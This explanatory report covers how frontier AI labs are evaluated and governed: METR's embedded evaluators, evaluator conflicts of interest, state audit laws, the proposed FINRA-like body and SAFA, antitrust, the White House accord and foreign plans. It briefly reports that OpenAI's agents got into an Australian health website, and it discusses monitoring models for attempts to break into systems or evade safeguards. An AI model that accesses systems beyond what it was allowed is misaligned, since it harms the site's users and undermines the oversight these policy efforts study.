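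Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or end their contract. The number of examiners also differs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thought a team this size would spend most of its time keeping up with documents.

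Working inside a company may also change the evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their new friends. He also said that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. It is difficult to give evaluators that access without risking friendships that make criticism harder. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic and METR have addressed a different risk, that secrets will spread through METR, by keeping the team separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

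### Rules for the evaluators themselves

No recognised standard defines what an outside evaluation of a frontier model must include or who is qualified to do one. In autumn 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter calling for such standards. They urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted each developer to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as its own safety staff. Neither Anthropic's lower tiers nor OpenAI's pilot would meet that last condition.

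METR proposed its own terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It said developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators should disclose redactions and limits on their access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a consortium that includes METR and Transluce, has published minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators have an interest in getting more access, and developers in giving less. None of these documents is binding, but readers can compare a contract with them.

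At the New York launch of a new AI evaluation group, attended by United Nations officials, California state senator Jerry McNerney called on governments and AI companies to create standards committees that would, among other things, help ensure evaluators could do their jobs properly. His proposal leaves open who would sit on the committees, the same question that divided ISO's members over OOXML.

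Curi reports that White House officials and AI executives see some existing evaluation groups as too close to the top AI companies, and that people at METR have also drawn criticism for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to join METR.

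METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Others in the field told Curi that AI research has always been a small community, and that people who have worked at the developers are well suited to evaluate their models. This is true, but conflicts of interest arise in the same way in most specialised professions.

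The criticism combines two opposite worries, that friends and former colleagues at a developer might make an evaluator too lenient, and that a belief that AI could kill everyone might make it too alarmed. Neither worry fits METR's November review well, because it found the risk low but questioned whether Anthropic had applied its own threshold correctly. A marriage to someone on an OpenAI board is a more specific conflict than membership of a movement, and an evaluator can disclose it and assign the work to someone else. Replacing METR with a commercial firm would remove some of these ties but might add others, as Accenture's business with Anthropic shows.

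### What California and Illinois require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on evaluators in autumn 2026. McNerney's SB 813 establishes standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Bauer-Kahan worked on both. The laws deal mainly with who evaluates models. Developers and officials can use a registry to check who an evaluator is, but it doesn't set how many attempts a model should get at a practice break-in or how much risk is acceptable.

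Newsom deferred the decision on audit criteria. He asked an expert group to report in November on whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit, and whether it should require developers of the most powerful systems to accept evaluators inside the company. The group could only recommend these rules.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual outside audits starting in 2028. The usual candidate for the audit criteria is the developer's own published safety framework. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework, the company has in effect set the criteria. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had fully followed its policy without asking why the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

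A 2021 New York City law requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, concludes that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers largely decided for themselves whether the law covered their tools, and when researchers checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18.

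Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the CDT guidelines, also warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an audit only because the law requires it. Auditors then find it harder to persuade anyone inside to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing done only for show. Both could be right, depending on whether the law specifies what the auditor must examine or only requires a report.

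### Accountants take their clients' money too

Listed companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them, and investors still rely on the results. One reason for AI evaluators to be more independent than these auditors is that auditors' independence once failed badly. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and another $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed the following year.

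Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms. Congress also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made directors independent of management responsible for hiring the auditors. If similar rules applied to AI, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating Claude and helping Anthropic sell it.

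Financial auditors also have advantages that don't depend on who pays. The law requires the audit, so a company can't avoid a difficult auditor by going without one. The auditor checks the accounts against common rules that the company did not write. If the auditor refuses to approve the accounts, the company can have trouble borrowing money or staying on the stock exchange. METR's doubts about Anthropic's threshold had no comparable consequence.

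Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares AI evaluation to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers paid the rating agencies and could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments put money into a common pool to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some support for making evaluators less dependent on the companies they test. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In a 2013 paper, they reported that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to claim falsely that a factory met the limit, and that the factories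 went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. The repeat measurements may have been just as important, and at an AI company they would require a second team with the same access as the first.

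## Plans for a frontier AI standards body in 2026

Outside evaluators have no common standard for judging AI companies and cannot make them act on the findings. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would write such a standard, test models against it and perhaps one day keep some of them off the market. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private version without government oversight.

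### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis published his essay a month after the US government had forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline. OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6 at launch, hoping to avoid being forced to take it offline too, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that American brokers pay for. AI companies would provide most of the new body's money, since it would need a lot of computing power and would compete with them for staff. It would work like this:

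1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class", and updates them as AI improves.
2. Any organisation with such a model becomes a "Frontier Lab". The body encourages it to publish technical details, protect its systems, vet key staff and pay for safety research.
3. The lab voluntarily shares each new frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. The body looks for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help where national security is involved.
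4. After release, the lab and the body work together on any critical vulnerabilities.
5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of deploying a frontier model in the United States.

At first the body would consult the labs when developing its tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger seemed serious enough.

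Hassabis's proposal is looser in some details than the press coverage suggested. He wrote only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, whereas TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described an independent majority. He also wrote that the review would last "up to 30 days", which Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, understood as at least 30 days. Under Hassabis's wording, a lab that handed over its model the day before launch would arguably have complied. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that the June executive order had also settled on 30 days, down from 90 in a draft that Trump put off signing after industry objections.

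Using benchmarks to define the frontier would turn technical arguments about testing into arguments about who has to take part. If the body used the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and set the threshold at 80 per cent, GPT-6 Astra would count as a frontier model when tested with OpenAI's own memory features but not when tested with ARC Prize's standard harness.

Raising the threshold for frontier models as AI improves could also exempt models that are still dangerous. A model that can break into a hospital's network might no longer count as frontier a year later, but the existence of better models would not make it less dangerous. Some Chinese open models are only months behind closed ones, so a rising threshold could exempt open models just as they acquired the abilities that had first worried officials. The body could keep a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities and a moving one for everything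 else. Hassabis did not say whether he had this in mind.

### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA regulates more than 3,000 brokerage firms. If it wants them to disclose a new kind of fee, it drafts a rule and files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The SEC publishes the draft for comment and approves or rejects it, although some routine changes take effect when filed. FINRA's examiners then check whether firms disclose the fee. If a firm doesn't, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

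A broker can't avoid all this by resigning, because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. FINRA also depends on this requirement to collect its fines. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect them, but a firm that refuses to pay can lose its membership and therefore most of its business.

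In 2024 another federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it thought the Constitution probably does not let a private organisation put a firm out of business without government review.

An AI body could copy FINRA's committees and fees without having its power. A developer that failed the tests could still release its model unless a law made approval a condition of sale, a step that comes last in Hassabis's plan. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, told reporters he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests. But he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory tests, and independent audits of whether companies met the standard, Kahn reports.

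FINRA has many critics even though the SEC oversees it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no high-risk firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers. Brad Bennett's criticism is harder to discount because he used to run FINRA's enforcement department. He has said some large brokers find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine from time to time than to comply.

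An agency other than the SEC could supervise the body. Other federal agencies also have explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies, although Kahn writes that none do. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar organisation for futures traders. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a non-profit, writes standards for the power grid, which become mandatory when federal energy regulators approve them. The grid is in some ways a better comparison for AI than stockbroking, because one company's failure can black out another's customers. Congress had to pass a law to create each arrangement, though.

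### From a federal body to a private one

Within a day of Hassabis's essay, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had welcomed it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct federal control. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Under that plan, the SEC would have overseen the body. Hassabis hoped to have the standards body running before the end of the year.

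The federal plan then stalled. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article from the technology news site The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

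Zuckerberg says each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Nvidia and Meta also had commercial reasons to object. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers of every size and gains when more of them build models faster. Meta has long released models that anyone can download, which are harder to fit into a system of approvals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons to support the body, since they would help write rules that later competitors would have to follow.

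Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. They had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

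An aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but this remains unconfirmed, and SAFA still appeared to be only a plan in early December.

### What SAFA would do

Most of what is known about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. 李 lists four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
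- working out what the developers' voluntary safety promises require in practice
- accrediting independent auditors

The second and third would be useful even if SAFA never punished anyone. Readers currently can't tell whether one company reports more incidents than another because it has more or because it counts them more honestly. A common definition would help, and companies could use it without revealing much about how they train their models.

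Accreditation is more delicate because, if SAFA accredited auditors, a body set up by three AI companies would decide who was qualified to audit those companies. It could shut out an evaluator its founders disliked, or set requirements that only large consulting firms could meet. Financial auditing had a similar problem before the Enron scandal, when the profession largely policed itself.

The working group had discussed several people for the top jobs, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat says the companies had already approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, but nobody had formally contacted some of the others. The list includes both Republicans and Democrats, which might help SAFA survive a change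 of government.

Two people on the list for scientific adviser already had roles in the field. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which SAFA might have to accredit. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Both have the right expertise, but Barnes would need to stay out of decisions about METR or its competitors, and Christiano would need to stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

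The group had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted SAFA to run its own as well. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. A body funded by AI companies could offer higher salaries and buy more computing power. But CAISI doesn't depend on developers for its budget, and government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons. If SAFA and CAISI tested the same model and disagreed, the developer could quote the more favorable result.

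The companies already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes advice on good practice and helps its members share information about threats. It does not license models or punish members. SAFA's organisers want it to take a more direct part in testing, but nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that new organisations like these don't necessarily solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public fears.

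### Who pays, and who is left out

SAFA's organisers did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. These developers could still come under its standards later if their models became capable enough, and would then face tests their competitors had written. Small browser makers are in a similar position at WHATWG, although WHATWG's rules don't decide whether anyone may release a browser. Hassabis's original plan reserved board seats for open-source representatives, but SAFA's organisers have not settled its membership rules.

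There is a good argument for testing open models especially carefully before release. A developer can patch a closed model or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Step 4 of Hassabis's plan, fixing serious problems after release, would hardly work for an open model. But an open developer may have less money for reviews, since it gives its main product away. SAFA would miss the models that are hardest to correct if it left these developers out, but including them without giving them a say would confirm their suspicions.

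Sacks criticized mandatory rules for their cost. At the end of November he called Amodei's latest proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would get rules written to suit them. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, quotes him as saying that big labs can absorb such fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but businesses with many small custom models cannot.

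Suppose, for example, that each review costs $5 million in staff time, computing and legal fees. That is 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 25 per cent for one that earns $20 million. Hassabis's plan would mostly spare small companies this burden because it exempts models below the frontier, and anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested.

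Deciding what to do about adapted models would be harder. If a bank trained an open frontier model further to read loan applications, the result could still score above the threshold, and the bank would need either a separate review or an exemption. But an exemption for adapted models would also cover a model trained to ignore its safeguards. AI safety advocates have long warned about downloaded models of this kind. One answer would be to exempt adaptations for a particular use and test the original on the assumption that somebody will remove its safeguards.

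### Antitrust

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which is a problem for a standards body founded by three of them. Amodei has asked for a waiver so that AI companies can coordinate on safety. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, has warned of "moat digging" ("moat" is business slang for anything that keeps competitors away).

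Companies have used safety standards in this way before. The US National Fire Protection Association writes an electrical code that many states adopt as law. In 1980 it was about to approve plastic pipes, which competed with steel ones, for electrical wiring. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The recruits had followed the association's rules, as had the Swedish committee's late arrivals in the OOXML vote. But the Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel maker behind the plan was not immune from antitrust law.

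The ruling doesn't make joint standards illegal. Courts generally accept them if they have a legitimate purpose and a fair process. A 2004 law reduces the damages that a standards organisation may have to pay if its procedures are open and balanced, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. An agreement among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on how to run a cyber test would probably be legally safe, particularly if they published the test and let others use it.

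An agreement to slow down would be much riskier. When competitors agree to produce less or release products later, their customers usually lose, and antitrust law treats such deals harshly. Safety is a difficult defence. A society of American engineers argued that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court held that competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Amodei's case for a slowdown is different in some ways, since it concerns harm to people who are not customers, but a company's lawyers would still worry about the resemblance.

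Government oversight would have helped SAFA defend itself against antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were exempt from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. SAFA could not argue this because no agency would supervise it. When the federal plan stalled, the companies lost some possible legal protection as well as the prospect of binding rules.

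A waiver could replace that protection, but a broad one would also cover the conduct that worries the FTC's chairman. Companies allowed to discuss the pace of development could agree on a pace that suited them. A safer waiver would cover only particular subjects, such as test methods and incident reports, and require a government official to be present if the companies discussed delaying a model.

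### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report on SAFA, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Meta, Nvidia, xAI (now part of Musk's SpaceX) and the three companies behind SAFA. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

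Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks that each company agreed to. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

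The accord does not name a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice. Each company can hire its own auditor and remains responsible for its own products, which is close to what Zuckerberg wanted. That may explain why he and Huang signed the accord after opposing a federal standards body.

On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on some dates, which CNA (2026) lists.

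| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place; "aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor hired in December can help a company write good standards, but will then have to judge controls it helped design. Alternatively, the auditor can wait until the standards are finished and check only whether the company follows them. Because the standards are internal, two companies could both pass their audits while allowing quite different behaviour. From New Year's Day, outsiders will at least be able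 to check whether the six companies have met the first deadline by asking each one which auditor it has hired.

### Rival plans, with and without penalties

| Plan | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who can punish | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body (July) | The body, at first in consultation with the labs | The body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories | Nobody at first; later, failing could keep a model off the US market | Models below the frontier |
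| SAFA | The body, set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Outside testers, and perhaps SAFA | Not announced | Meta and many open-model developers, at first |
| White House accord (September) | The signatories | Each company and the auditor it hires | Nobody | Companies that have not signed |
| Amodei's proposals to Congress (November) | Congress, in outline | Independent auditors and embedded evaluators | The government, which could block training or release | Not settled |
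| Australia's plan (November) | The government | Independent evaluators | A new regulator | Companies below a frontier threshold not yet set |
| Paris call (November) | Not settled | Independent assessors | Nobody | Governments and companies that did not join |
| China's global organisation | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | In principle, no country |

Amodei had wanted a stronger system than Hassabis from the start. In June he proposed a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block unsafe models. On 30 November he asked Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies. He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Hassabis's review comes before a model's public release, but this wait would apply to use inside the company,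 where a model that speeds up AI research might do the most to accelerate the race.

Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," as quoted by Ya Libnan. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Such limits would first require agreement on how to measure how far AI surpasses people. By then, no new laws had been passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay, so neither his proposals nor the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, had taken effect.

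Australia had gone further than the US federal government, but only in its stated plans. On 10 November it said it would require frontier AI companies operating there to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The same day, the government released a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian health website, and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

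Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft legislation, start date or threshold for deciding which models count. A parliamentary committee later added some detail in 46 non-binding recommendations. It suggested that companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Developers would not need separate teams of evaluators for every country, but Australia would rely on institutes such as CAISI, which have no power to demand access. The committee also wanted to stop regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must report, which would give companies less reason to hide accidents. Regulators could still investigate independently.

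An American rule would matter much more than an Australian one, which could shut a company out of a market of fewer than 30 million people. Foreign regulators often rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines, and Kahn thinks a strict American AI body could become a de facto global authority in the same way. But he notes that a government could still build a dangerous model for its own army, since that model would never need approval for sale in the United States.

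The voluntary Paris call for independent assessments was one of several international appeals that autumn. In September, 21 countries and the EU had asked for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reports. At the end of November, Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

China objects to American leadership of such a system. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China has since called for a global body open to all countries, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. The objection is reasonable, since Hassabis's rules would cover Chinese models but he offered China no say in writing them. China's own proposal does not yet specify practical details, such as who could examine an unreleased Chinese model.

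Some Chinese developers also disagree about what makes AI safe. According to TechCentral, Zhipu founder Tang Jie argues that security comes from giving many people access to the technology. If a company like his published a model that had failed an American test, the US government could forbid American cloud companies to host it, but people could still download it and run it themselves.
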